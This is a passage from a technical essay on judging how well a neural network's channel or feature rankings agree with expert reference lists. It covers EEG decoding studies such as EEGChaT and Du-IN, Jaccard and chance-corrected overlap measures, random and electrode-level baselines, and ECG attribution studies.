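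The list's length also fits. Like Du-IN's weight-based list, it has exactly ten channels for every patient, while the anatomical selection averaged 12.25. Wang and colleagues could have made their own twelve lists, but they describe human selection as a last resort because it is slow and laborious.

The accuracies are consistent with this as well. Wang and colleagues ran Du-IN's network, without pretraining, on the manual channels and on the channels that EEGChaT had selected. The difference was largest for patients 8 and 12:

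| Channels | Source of the result | Patient 8 | Patient 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du-IN's top ten | Zheng and colleagues | 52.35% | 44.76% |
| "Manually selected" | Wang and colleagues | 49.83% | 47.42% |
| EEGChaT's top ten | Wang and colleagues | 27.46% | 25.14% |

The manual channels gave about the same results as Du-IN's in both patients. Any good list would have raised the accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than it may look.

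A later paper by Du-IN's group shows how the wording could have arisen. In *BrainStratify*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that Du-IN ranks channels by "the learned weight distribution", and class this as a supervised method, meaning one that needs labelled data. Yet in their review of other work they describe Du-IN as combining "manually selected channels". Perhaps they meant only that a researcher had picked the channels before the main training began, but a reader who saw just that phrase would naturally imagine an expert looking at brain scans.

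Wang and colleagues may still have used a different list or a hand-edited version of Du-IN's. Comparing their channels with the published coordinates would show whether they did.

If the lists are the same, the reported overlap largely compares two networks trained on the same patients, recordings and word labels. Finding many of the same channels with both would still make it somewhat less likely that EEGChaT's ranking is an accident of its architecture, because EEGChaT calculates its weights afresh for each recording, while Du-IN's first layer has fixed weights.

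But agreement between the networks can't rule out that both are relying on an accident of the data. In the earlier example of the cable that leaks the patient's voice into a visual-cortex channel, both networks would probably rank that channel highly, so the fault would raise the overlap. A neurologist working from anatomy would have left the channel out, and the disagreement might have led someone to check the cable.

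As one might expect, EEGChaT agreed slightly more closely with the reference list when it was trained together with Du-IN's own network than with EEGConformer (mean Jaccard index 0.57, compared with 0.53). But Du-IN's network is also a better classifier than EEGConformer, which could by itself explain such a small difference.

Studies of this dataset have continued to use ten channels. *Teaching neural decoders with language* (2026) uses "ten fixed channels per participant" from the same recordings. A fixed selection makes decoders easier to compare, which is all that most of these studies need. It is a problem only when someone treats the selection as expert opinion.

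### Other ways a reference set can be circular

Removing the word labels from the selection method doesn't necessarily remove the circularity. *BrainStratify* replaces the signals in some channels with signals from another time, trains a network to spot the replacements, and groups the channels according to the attention between them. None of this requires knowing which word the patient said. But the last step does use the labels, because it chooses among the groups by how well each one supports decoding. The chosen groups average 11.33 channels and give an accuracy of 57.79%, compared with 58.24% for ten channels ranked by Du-IN's method.

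That experiment also included a simpler selection method, which tests each channel alone and keeps the ten that decode best. Accuracy with these was only 48.05%. The researchers think this is because testing channels singly misses those that complement each other. Two lists made from the same recordings and labels can therefore differ considerably, so a model's overlap with such a list depends partly on which selection method the earlier researchers used. It may also depend on how much labelled data they had, as *BrainStratify* warns that channels selected with few labels often miss the relevant activity.

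Human experts can introduce circularity too, when their annotations partly reproduce the model's output. If cardiologists see a model's heatmap before they mark the important part of an ECG, their marks may shift towards the areas it highlights. The same can happen when annotators correct a computer's suggested outline instead of drawing their own, because accepting a roughly correct outline is easier than replacing it.

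The expert's list probably most often depends on the model because a researcher searches the literature after seeing the model's ranking. Patient 10's channels are again an example. The angular gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus and the fusiform cortex are not among the speech-production areas that Zheng and colleagues name, but neuroscientists have linked all three to reading. Since the patients were reading words from a screen, a researcher could cite that work and report that the ranking agrees with prior knowledge. That explanation might be correct. But if the researcher would have accepted either the speech areas or the reading areas, the ranking had a much better chance of matching than readers of the write-up would think.

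### Making an independent list

The simplest safeguard is to fix the reference set before training the model and publish it with a date. For a list based on regions, this includes naming the regions, citing the papers that support them, and stating the rule for turning regions into channels. Researchers can still discuss unexpected regions afterwards, but readers will know which ones the researchers predicted.

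The experts should not have seen the model's rankings, and preferably not the recordings either. A neurologist might look through the recordings and mark the channels that change whenever the patient speaks. That list doesn't depend on any network, but it could still include the channel with the leaking cable. A list based only on brain scans and electrode positions avoids this, but it loses some information about the individual patient, because the exact position of speech areas varies from person to person. If the experts have time, it's worth making both lists.

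For the Du-IN patients, a researcher could give two neurologists the coordinates and region names of all the channels, without the decoding results, and ask them to make their lists separately. Each neurologist would have about 1,300 channels to consider (about 110 per patient), but could rule out most of them a whole electrode at a time. Comparing the two sets of lists would also provide the missing figure for agreement between experts.

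It would help if the neurologists ranked their channels by confidence instead of just naming ten. They might be sure of three channels, think another four likely, and include the last three only to fill the list. A model that misses the three certain channels but finds the other seven has a Jaccard index of 7/13. A model that finds the certain channels but misses three of the others has the same index, even though it is a better match. Ranking would also let researchers repeat the comparison with lists of different lengths, and the neurologists could list fewer than ten channels for a patient like patient 10.

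Finally, researchers should record who made the list, what they looked at and what instructions they had. A sentence or two is enough, such as "two epilepsy specialists chose the channels from scans, without access to the recordings" or "we took the ten channels with the largest weights in Du-IN". From the second, readers would know to treat the overlap as agreement between two networks.

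## Measuring the overlap and comparing it with chance

EEGChaT's top ten channels and the ten "manually selected" channels shared five to eight channels, depending on the patient. Wang and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index of 0.53 and call this a high degree of overlap. They don't give the index for a random selection, or for one based only on a rough idea of where the relevant channels are.

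### The Jaccard index

Suppose two lists of length $k$ share $h$ channels. Adding the two lengths counts each shared channel twice, so there are $2k - h$ distinct channels, and the Jaccard index (shared channels divided by distinct ones) is

$$J = \frac{h}{2k - h}$$

With lists of ten, the index can take only eleven values, so the published figures convert exactly into numbers of shared channels:

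| Shared channels | Jaccard index | Patients, with EEGConformer as classifier | Patients, with Du-IN's network as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0 | 2 |

With EEGConformer, the lists share 82 of a possible 120 channels, or 6.8 per patient. With Du-IN's network, they share 86, or 7.2 per patient. The rise in the mean index from 0.53 to 0.57 therefore amounts to four more shared channels across twelve patients.

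The index also rises faster as the overlap grows. A sixth shared channel adds 0.10, while a ninth adds 0.15. The mean Jaccard index is therefore slightly higher when results are uneven. A model that shares five channels for one patient and nine for another averages 0.58, but a model that shares seven for both averages 0.54. Also reporting the number of shared channels avoids this problem, and that number is easier to understand.

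### What two random lists would share

If someone picked ten of a patient's roughly 110 channels at random, each pick would have a 10 in 110 chance of being on the reference list, so the expected overlap is $10 \times 10/110$, or about 0.9 channels. The corresponding Jaccard index is about 0.05.

The probability of sharing exactly $h$ channels follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. It is the number of ways to pick $h$ of the ten reference channels and $10-h$ of the 100 others, divided by the number of ways to pick any ten channels from 110:

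$$P(h) = \frac{\binom{10}{h}\binom{100}{10-h}}{\binom{110}{10}}$$

For five shared channels, this gives

$$P(5) = \frac{252 \times 75{,}287{,}520}{4.69 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.00040$$

The probability of sharing six channels is about 0.00002, and larger overlaps add almost nothing, so the chance of sharing five or more is about 0.0004, or one in 2,400. EEGChaT reached five even in its worst patient. The number of channels varies from 72 to 158, but even with 72 the chance is only 0.003, so this kind of luck can't explain the result.

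### What finding the right electrode would achieve

A random draw from all 110 channels is a weak baseline because it ignores how the channels are grouped on electrodes. Each electrode carries 8 to 16 channels, and about 80% of the top ten channels that Zheng and colleagues selected came from a single electrode. If EEGChaT's reference list is Du-IN's, as seems likely, a model could score well by finding that electrode and picking channels on it at random.

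The following is an illustrative calculation from published averages, not a result for any actual patient. Suppose eight of the ten reference channels lie on one electrode, and the model picks all ten of its channels from that electrode at random:

| Channels on the electrode | Expected number shared | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 × 8/16 = 5 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 10 × 8/12 = 6.7 | 0.50 |
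| 10 | 10 × 8/10 = 8 | 0.67 |

EEGChaT's averages were 6.8 and 0.53. Twelve channels is probably the most realistic size, since the anatomical selection for Du-IN averaged 12.25 channels, about one electrode. Finding the right electrode could explain most of the overlap, perhaps nearly all of it.

The one-in-2,400 figure also assumes that the model picks each channel separately, but a model that favours one electrode will get many reference channels or hardly any. With 110 channels and 12 per electrode, there are about nine electrodes. A model that chose one at random and took ten of its channels would have a one in nine chance of including at least six reference channels. The chance of doing this for all twelve patients would still be only about one in 280 billion, so EEGChaT has almost certainly learned something about where the reference channels are. It's much less clear that it can tell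 a good channel from a poor one a few millimetres away.

The calculation would change if EEGChaT had spread its choices over several electrodes. If it had chosen only seven channels on the main electrode, random picks there would have shared just 4.7, and an overlap of 6.8 would mean it had chosen those seven very well. Wang and colleagues report only the size of each overlap, not the channels, so readers can't check whether the choices were spread out.

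Anyone with the lists could check this in a few minutes. For each patient, they would count how many of the model's ten channels lie on each electrode, draw the same number of channels from each electrode at random, and measure the draw's overlap with the reference list. They would repeat the draw several thousand times. If the model's overlap is higher than in nearly all the random draws, the model has picked out particular channels as well as electrodes.

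Researchers who work with images have used a strict baseline of this kind for years. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which an importance map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object that the model is supposed to recognise. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the paper included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) lists scores of 69.6% for that baseline and 77.1% for Excitation Backprop, which, unlike the baseline, examines the model. Without the baseline for comparison, the 77.1% would give a much too favourable impression of the method. On a harder set of images, with small objects and something else distracting in view, the baseline scored 42.4% and Excitation Backprop scored 56.6%.

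In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) review 362 publications on evaluating explanations. They warn that trivial baselines, such as a focus on the centre, can score well against human annotations. They recommend comparing explanations with naive or random baselines even where no accepted threshold exists. For implanted electrodes, the naive baseline should include the right electrode.

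### Subtracting chance from the score

Researchers can account for chance in the overlap measure itself instead of reporting it separately. The best-known way comes from work on the stability of feature selection, where researchers test whether a method keeps choosing the same inputs when its training data change. These tests also compare lists, so the same formulas can be used to compare a model's list with an expert's.

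Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed dividing the overlap above chance by the largest overlap above chance that is possible. For two lists of length $k$ from $n$ inputs, the expected overlap is $k^2/n$, which gives

$$I = \frac{h - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

Identical lists score 1, and random lists score 0 on average. For EEGChaT, the index is $(6.83 - 0.91)/(10 - 0.91)$, or about 0.65.

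Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, prove that for lists of equal length this measure equals Fleiss' kappa, with each list treated as a rater that labels every channel "selected" or "not selected". They also repeat a common scale on which values below 0.40 are poor, those from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and those above 0.75 are excellent. On that scale, EEGChaT's agreement with the reference list is intermediate to good.

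The index depends on what the researcher assumes about chance. Kuncheva's general formula, (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected), works with any expected value. If channels are chosen at random from the right 16-channel electrode, the expected overlap is 5 channels, and EEGChaT's index falls from 0.65 to 0.37. If the electrode has 12 channels, the expected overlap is 6.7 channels, and the index falls to 0.05. Researchers who report a chance-corrected score therefore need to state what kind of chance they assumed.

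### The length of the lists

Longer lists overlap more by chance. For two random lists with the expected number of inputs in common, the Jaccard index is

$$J = \frac{k}{2n - k}$$

With 110 channels, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05 for lists of 10, 0.16 for lists of 30 and 0.38 for lists of 60. Two random lists of 60 channels would therefore score higher, on average, than the 0.33 that EEGChaT scored for patient 12 with lists of 10.

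Kuncheva gives a small example with two rankings of ten features. Here are some of the values they produce:

| Length of the lists | Shared features | Jaccard index | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The Jaccard index is highest for lists of nine features, even though these lists share only eight, the fewest that any two lists of nine from the same ten features can share.

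Comparing the overlap with chance matters most when a model has few inputs, as many clinical models do. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) compares the top features from two explanation methods and reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.84 for lists of ten. It warns that the index can be inflated as the list length $k$ approaches the number of features, and leaves out one dataset because it has only four. A top-ten list from 15 blood tests would have the same problem, because two random lists would share 6.7 tests on average, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.5.

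The table also shows how sensitive the result can be to $k$. The Jaccard index doubles between four and five features. A researcher who tried several lengths and reported only the best one would overstate the agreement. It's better to fix the main length beforehand and plot the score for a range of other lengths, along with the score for random lists at each length.

Sometimes the two lists can't have the same length. If the model's list has $k$ inputs and the reference list has $m$, the Jaccard index is $h/(k + m - h)$, which can't exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. In the earlier example, the model's ten channels all lie among the 30 speech-related ones, so its Jaccard index of 0.33 is the highest possible for lists of these lengths.

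*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) avoids this by making the model's list the same length as the reference. If the abnormal heartbeats in a recording cover 400 data points, it takes the 400 points with the highest importance scores. A perfect score is then possible however long the abnormal part is.

Where a researcher wants to keep both lengths, a version of the chance correction allows for the difference. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, use

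$$\frac{h - km/n}{\sqrt{km} - km/n}$$

If the model's ten channels are all among the expert's 30, out of 110 channels in total, the score is 0.50. Replacing the square root with the length of the shorter list would raise it to 1, but Bommert and Rahnenführer reject that choice because a short list would then count as identical to any longer list that contained it. Which score is fairer depends on what the expert meant. If the expert meant that all 30 channels matter, the model missed 20 of them, but if the expert meant only that the important channels are somewhere among the 30, the model made no mistakes.

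### Other measures and what they reward

Most alternatives to the Jaccard index differ in how they treat the order of the inputs, or in which kind of mistake they penalise:

| Measure | Calculation | What raises the score | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice index (also called F1) | Twice the shared inputs, divided by the two lengths added together | Overlap, as with Jaccard | For comparison with studies that report it |
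| Precision at $k$ | Shared inputs divided by the length of the model's list | Few choices outside the reference set | The reference set is broad, such as a brain region |
| Recall at $k$ | Shared inputs divided by the length of the reference list | Few reference inputs missed | Missing a relevant input is costly |
| Kuncheva's index | Overlap above chance, divided by its maximum | Overlap that random lists wouldn't have | Datasets or lists differ in size |
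| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two sets of ranks | The same order from top to bottom | The expert has ranked every input |
| Rank-biased overlap | Average overlap over all list lengths, with short lists counting most | Agreement near the top | Both lists are ranked, but may be incomplete |
| Area under the curve | Chance that a random reference input outranks a random other input | Reference inputs generally above the others | There is no natural place to cut the ranking |
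| Share of weight | Importance on reference inputs divided by total importance | Weight concentrated on the reference set | The scores are non-negative, like attention weights |
| Intersection over union | The Jaccard index for pixels or time points | Covering the marked area and little else | The extent of a lesion or abnormal beat matters |
| Pointing game | Whether the highest-scoring point is in the marked area | A single correct first choice | Only the rough location matters |

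Dice, precision and recall all equal $h/k$ when the two lists have the same length. EEGChaT's mean is 0.68 on each of these measures, which looks better than 0.53 but comes from the same overlap.

Plain accuracy, the proportion of all channels on which the two lists agree, is a poor measure of overlap. Most of the 110 channels are on neither list, and each of these counts as an agreement. Two lists of ten that share one channel disagree about only 18 channels, so their accuracy is 84%, even though chance would produce about the same overlap. Pixel accuracy has a related weakness in images. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that it separated explanation methods less clearly than intersection over union and F1 did, and attributed this to pixel accuracy not penalising false positives relative to the size of the object.

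Rank correlation suits fewer cases than its popularity suggests. It treats a swap between ranks 1 and 2 like a swap between ranks 109 and 110, although the second swap doesn't matter. Few experts could rank 110 channels, either. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), which compares explanations of models used in course design, reports both Spearman's rank correlation for the whole order and the Jaccard index for the top ten. It uses the top ten because a teacher can act on only a limited number of features. The same reasoning applies to a surgeon or engineer who can use only a few channels.

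Rank-biased overlap is a compromise between the two. It calculates the proportion shared by the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{h_d}{d}$$

Here $h_d$ is the number of items shared by the top $d$ of both rankings. The researcher chooses $p$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller $p$ puts more emphasis on the top of the rankings. Rank-biased overlap has no built-in correction for chance, so it needs a random baseline too. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes an alternative that corrects for chance and gives more weight to disagreements near the top.

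The share of weight suits EEGChaT, whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. It needs no cutoff because it is just the sum of the weights on the ten reference channels. An even spread over 110 channels would give 9%. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses this measure, called the "energy game", for images, with a box around the object as the reference set. A model that put 60% of its weight on one reference channel would score well even if it gave the other nine no weight.

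When experts have graded their choices, a weighted Jaccard index can take the grades into account. It compares the expert's and the model's weights for each input, then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a neurologist gives three points to each of three channels, two points to each of four and one point to each of three. Two models each name ten channels, which get two points apiece, and each model finds seven of the neurologist's ten. Both have an ordinary Jaccard index of 0.54, but the weighted index is 0.38 for the model that misses the three top-graded channels and 0.54 for the one that misses the three lowest-graded. *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024) used the weighted index to compare explanations with experts and clinical guidelines. The experts and the guidelines scored 0.75 against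 each other, which is a useful benchmark for a model.

### How the choice of measure can change the winner

Suppose an expert marks four of twelve channels as relevant. Two models rank all twelve, and the table shows where each places the expert's four:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the four reference channels | 2, 3, 4, 12 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Reference channels in the top four | 3 | 2 |
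| Jaccard index for the top four | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |

The area under the curve is the fraction of pairs in which a reference channel outranks one of the other channels. Four reference channels and eight others make 32 pairs. In model 1, the reference channels at ranks 2, 3 and 4 each outrank seven others, and the one at rank 12 outranks none, which gives 21/32. In model 2, the four reference channels outrank eight, seven, six and six others, which gives 27/32.

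Model 1 is clearly better by the Jaccard index, but model 2 is better by the other two measures. Model 1 is the better choice for someone who plans to record from only four channels, because its top four include more of the relevant ones. However, it ranks one of the relevant channels last, so model 2 is the better choice if the question is whether a model broadly distinguishes relevant from irrelevant channels.

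The area under the curve can overstate the agreement when the reference set is small. If a model ranked the ten reference channels 11th to 20th out of 110, its area under the curve would be 0.90, yet its top ten would contain none of them. The pointing game has the opposite problem, because its result depends on a single point.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how fragile the pointing game is because it relies on a single pixel. They trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits, in which each pixel's contribution can be read directly from the model. The pixel with the largest contribution was always in the area of the digit, so the model scored 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel equally for all ten digits, so that it made the largest contribution. This raised every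 digit's score by the same amount, so the predictions stayed the same and accuracy remained at 79.51%, but the pointing game score dropped to 0%. In a measure based on the top 50 pixels, the change would have displaced at most one of them.

Researchers can easily end up reporting the measure that makes their method look best. Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 measures for stability alone, and noted that choosing among them can lead to unintentional publication bias. Researchers can guard against this simply by picking the measure before seeing the results. Publishing the lists is better still, because readers can then calculate any measure they want.

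### Neighbours that carry the same signal

All the measures of shared inputs described so far count a near miss as a complete miss. If the expert lists channel 5 on an electrode and the model picks channel 6, that choice adds nothing to the score, although the two channels may carry almost the same information. Bommert and Rahnenführer similarly criticize most stability measures for treating nearly identical features as different just because their names differ. Genes involved in the same biological process are a typical example of such features.

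Similar inputs can also keep each other off the model's list. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows this in a simulation where several features are good proxies for one hidden variable. Any one of them would predict better than the remaining features, but the selection method alternates among them, so each is chosen less often than many weaker features. Statisticians call this "splitting the vote". Averaging EEGChaT's weights over nine training runs could have the same effect on neighbouring channels.

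How serious this problem is for implanted electrodes depends on how researchers prepare the recordings. Zheng and colleagues note that raw signals on the same electrode are highly correlated, but that bipolar referencing, which they used, removes much of this correlation. Neighbouring channels in their data may therefore be less interchangeable than one would guess from the distance between them. Researchers should measure the correlations in the prepared recordings before treating neighbouring channels as interchangeable.

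The easiest way to allow for near misses is to accept a match within a fixed distance. *There and Back Again* (2020), for instance, counts a hit in the pointing game if the highest point is within 15 pixels of the object. On an electrode, the tolerance could be one position in either direction. Suppose the expert lists A3, A6, A9 and B4, where the letter stands for the electrode, and the model picks A4, A6, A10 and C1. Only A6 matches exactly, so the Jaccard index is 1/7, or 0.14. With a tolerance of one position, A4 also matches A3 and A10 matches A9, which raises the index to 3/5, or 0.60.

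Each channel should count in only one match. Otherwise a model that picked A2 and A4 would get credit twice for matching the expert's A3. Bommert and Rahnenführer found this fault in an earlier measure, which could give a perfect score when a long list of near-duplicates was compared with a short list. Their own measure connects every pair of unmatched features whose similarity is above a threshold, then finds the largest set of these pairs in which no feature appears twice.

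A tolerant rule also makes it easier for random lists to match. If a reference channel's two neighbours count as well, a random pick has up to three times the chance of hitting it. Bommert and Rahnenführer therefore draw random lists of the same lengths, score them with the same tolerant rule, and subtract the average score to correct for chance. They compared measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features. The only tolerant measure without a chance correction, an extension of the Jaccard index, gave very different results from the others.

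Another option is to group the inputs and score the groups, which can change which method looks best. *MCIR* (2026) measured how consistently several methods chose the same top 30 features across random samples of the data. With samples of 20%, the paper's method had a Jaccard index of 0.585 and a competitor, PCIR, had 0.673. When strongly correlated features counted as equivalent, the paper's method scored higher, at 0.641 compared with 0.617 for PCIR. The paper cautions that correlated features don't necessarily have the same function. For example, two neighbouring brain areas may be active at the same time during speech, while one moves the lips and the other registers the sound of the voice.

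Channels recorded inside the brain can naturally be grouped by electrode and by anatomical region. A region score might compare the proportion of the model's top ten channels that lie in the speech areas with the proportion of all the patient's channels that lie there. If eight of the top ten are in speech areas that contain 30 of the 110 channels, the model has chosen speech-area channels at about three times the rate expected by chance (80% against 27%). This score suits a reference set that names regions, because no one has to invent a list of ten exact channels.

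A region score can't distinguish between two models that choose different channels in the same region. EEGChaT's results need scores at both levels, one for how often the model found the electrode with the most reference channels and one for how much better than random its choices were on that electrode.

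## What published comparisons have found

As a more practical test than overlap, Wang and colleagues also trained new classifiers on EEGChaT's ten channels and on the ten reference channels, and measured how many words each classifier could identify. In some patients, the two sets of channels overlapped heavily but gave very different accuracies.

### Accuracy on EEGChaT's channels

EEGConformer identified 19.87% of the words on average when it used all of a patient's channels (guessing would give 1.6%). When Wang and colleagues retrained it from scratch on EEGChaT's top ten channels, it identified 33.95%, and on the reference channels 39.69%. EEGChaT's channels therefore gave about 70% of the improvement that the reference channels did. Wang and colleagues call the performance "comparable" and conclude that the method has "a certain level of interpretability".

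The next table compares the accuracy gap with the overlap. The gap is accuracy on EEGChaT's channels minus accuracy on the reference channels, in percentage points, with the range across patients in brackets.

| Shared channels | Mean gap with EEGConformer | Mean gap with Du-IN's network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −14.6 (one patient) | no patients |
| 6 | −6.7 (−14.1 to −1.5) | −16.1 (−22.4 to −8.8) |
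| 7 | −3.9 (−7.9 to −1.9) | −3.0 (−6.7 to +1.4) |
| 8 | −3.9 (−14.7 to +4.5) | −0.5 (−1.1 to +0.1) |
| 9 | no patients | +0.7 (+0.1 to +1.3) |

With Du-IN's network, the overlap predicts accuracy fairly well. The gap almost disappears in patients whose lists share eight or nine channels but is large in those whose lists share six, such as patients 8 and 12.

With EEGConformer, the overlap is a much poorer guide to the gap between the two lists. The lists share eight channels in four patients, yet the gaps for these patients range from 4.5 points in favour of EEGChaT's list (patient 4) to 14.7 points against it (patient 11). The lead in patient 4 may be partly due to chance, since there are only about 300 test recordings, but the gap in patient 11 is too large for chance to explain.

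Patient 11's results also show how much a single channel can matter. When Wang and colleagues trained EEGChaT together with Du-IN's network, EEGChaT's list for this patient shared nine channels with the reference list instead of eight. When they then trained EEGConformer on the channels in the new list, its accuracy rose from 31.23% to 47.95%.

These accuracies measure how much information about the words the ten channels contain, which may differ from how much EEGChaT relied on them. Suppose a model uses channel A and ignores channel B, which carries the same signal. If a faulty ranking lists B instead of A, a new classifier trained on B will do just as well, so its accuracy won't reveal the mistake. Conversely, a model may rely on poor channels because it never learned to use the better ones among the 110. A faithful ranking will then list the poor channels, and a classifier trained on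 them will do badly.

Something like this may have happened in the patients with the least overlap. With Du-IN's network, the lists shared only six channels in patients 3, 8, 10 and 12. EEGChaT and Du-IN's network also did worst in these four patients when they had all the channels, with accuracies of 9 to 17%, compared with 25 to 72% in the others. These models had learned little, but the rankings may still describe them correctly. To test whether they do, researchers would have to remove inputs from the original model instead of training a new one.

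The retraining experiment also needs the same strict baseline as the overlap, which here means a classifier trained on ten random channels from the electrode with the most reference channels. If the reference list is Du-IN's own, as seems likely, the comparison that uses Du-IN's network probably favours that list.

### Scalp recordings

*DBConformer* bases its finding about the motor electrodes (C3, Cz and C4) on a picture of the attention weights in 32 trials from each of four datasets. The paper leaves out a fifth dataset that contains only those three electrodes.

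The researchers could also have reported the share of weight on these three electrodes. If the weight were spread evenly, they would hold 21% of it in the 14-channel dataset and 5% in the 59-channel one. It's hard to judge by eye how far the model exceeds those figures.

When the researchers replaced the attention module with a plain average over channels, accuracy fell. This suggests that unequal weights help, but not that the weight on C3, Cz and C4 is the reason. The module also comes after a transformer that has already mixed the channels, so a high weight on C3 may partly reflect signals from other channels.

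Rajpura and Meena (2024), in *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, used retraining to compare a model's EEG channels with an expert list. They used EEGConformer to distinguish left-fist from right-fist movements, real or imagined, in 64-channel scalp recordings. They trained a separate model for each participant and analysed 16 of the 109, all of whose models had accuracy at least ten points above chance.

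The channels were ranked with Grad-CAM, which multiplies the activity inside a network by gradients that show how that activity affects the score for a given answer. The top ten channels for each fist made 17 in all, because three were on both lists. The expert list had 21 channels near the motor cortex.

Accuracy averaged 72.60% with all 64 channels, 70.85% with the 21 motor channels and 66.63% with the 17 Grad-CAM channels. Only the drop to the Grad-CAM channels was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The motor channels gave higher accuracy than the Grad-CAM channels in 12 of the 16 participants. In one of those 12, accuracy on right-fist movements was 80% with the motor channels and 42.5% with the Grad-CAM channels.

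Rajpura and Meena conclude that accuracy alone is not enough for choosing a model. Their models using all the channels and those using only the motor channels were about equally accurate, but Grad-CAM highlighted different channels in them. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for the difference is again a picture, and they don't report how many of the 17 Grad-CAM channels were among the 21 motor channels.

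Choosing participants who had high 64-channel accuracy also makes the full set of channels look better than it is. High accuracy is partly luck, so these participants' accuracy would tend to fall in a second experiment. This affects the comparison between the two shorter lists less directly. But the expert list had 21 channels and the other had 17, and neither was compared with a random list of the same length.

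### Heart signals

Cardiologists have a detailed vocabulary for ECG features, so researchers can check whether a network has learned the same features on its own. *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* (Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to measure how much a network's performance depends on known features. The method prevents the network from learning a chosen feature, which forces it to find others.

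Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, studied two networks that estimate a person's age and sex from an ECG. From each of 100,000 ECGs they took 245 standard measurements, such as the height and width of each wave. They trained simpler "student" models on half of the ECGs to predict each network's output (not the person's real age or sex) from those measurements, and tested them on the other half.

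Linear students explained 57.1% of the variation in the age network's output and 49.4% in the sex network's. Small neural-network students explained 70.2% and 68.5%, respectively. Attia and colleagues conclude that networks "extract features in a similar manner to human experts" and add new features. They also acknowledge other possible explanations for the unexplained 30%, including vague definitions of the standard features and false associations in the training data.

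They then did the reverse and tried to recover each standard measurement from the 640 numbers inside the network. Heart rate could be recovered especially well from the age network, which explained 83.5% of the variation in the time between beats. Yet heart rate explained less than 0.1% of the variation in age among these people. A network can therefore contain an expert's feature that is of little use for its task. Repeating the test on an untrained network with random parameters would help, because heart rate might be recoverable from that too.

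In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022), Bender, Beinecke and colleagues compared a network with the criteria cardiologists use for diagnosis. Other researchers had trained the network on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. Bender and colleagues applied it to 600 recordings from Chinese hospitals: 200 showing atrial fibrillation, 200 showing left bundle branch block (a fault in the pathway that carries the heartbeat signal to the left ventricle) and 200 from healthy people. They used integrated gradients to give each point in a recording a score, which is positive if the point counts towards the diagnosis and negative if it counts against it. Then they averaged the scores over beats and patients.

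Several results matched textbook cardiology. In healthy recordings, P waves counted strongly against atrial fibrillation, in which the P wave is missing. T waves that pointed in the normal direction counted against left bundle branch block, in which they usually point opposite to the QRS complex. For both conditions, the scores separated patients from healthy people best in lead V1, where cardiologists look for signs of each. Bender and colleagues repeated the analysis on older German recordings, made with different equipment, and got similar results. They conclude that the network "learned cardiology textbook knowledge".

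The scores did not fully match expert knowledge. The network seemed not to have learned some signs of left bundle branch block in the left-sided leads. In individual recordings of atrial fibrillation, the highest scores usually fell on the R wave, the tall peak of the QRS complex, and only rarely where a P wave was missing. The spacing of the R waves matters for this diagnosis, but the method can't show whether the network used their spacing or their shape. In noisy recordings, high scores often fell on the noise, though the network sometimes still gave the right diagnosis.

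Part of this pattern may come from the method. Bender and colleagues used a flat line at zero as the starting point for integrated gradients, which makes the score for point $i$

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \times \bar{g}_i$$

where $x_i$ is the voltage and $\bar{g}_i$ is the average gradient between the flat line and the real recording. Tall R waves get large scores even if the gradient is moderate. The place where a P wave is missing is nearly flat, so its score has to be small, however much the network depends on the absence. Other attribution methods gave different pictures of the same recordings. Bender and colleagues preferred integrated gradients because its results were the "most distinct", which isn't evidence that they were the most faithful.

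Unlike these three studies, *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) compared importance scores with marks that experts had made on the same recordings. The network it tested separates normal from abnormal ECGs. Two experts marked the important parts of 20 recordings without seeing the diagnosis or the network's prediction, so neither could influence their marks. They marked both the standard 12-lead ECG and CineECG, which reconstructs the path of the heart's electrical activity in three dimensions.

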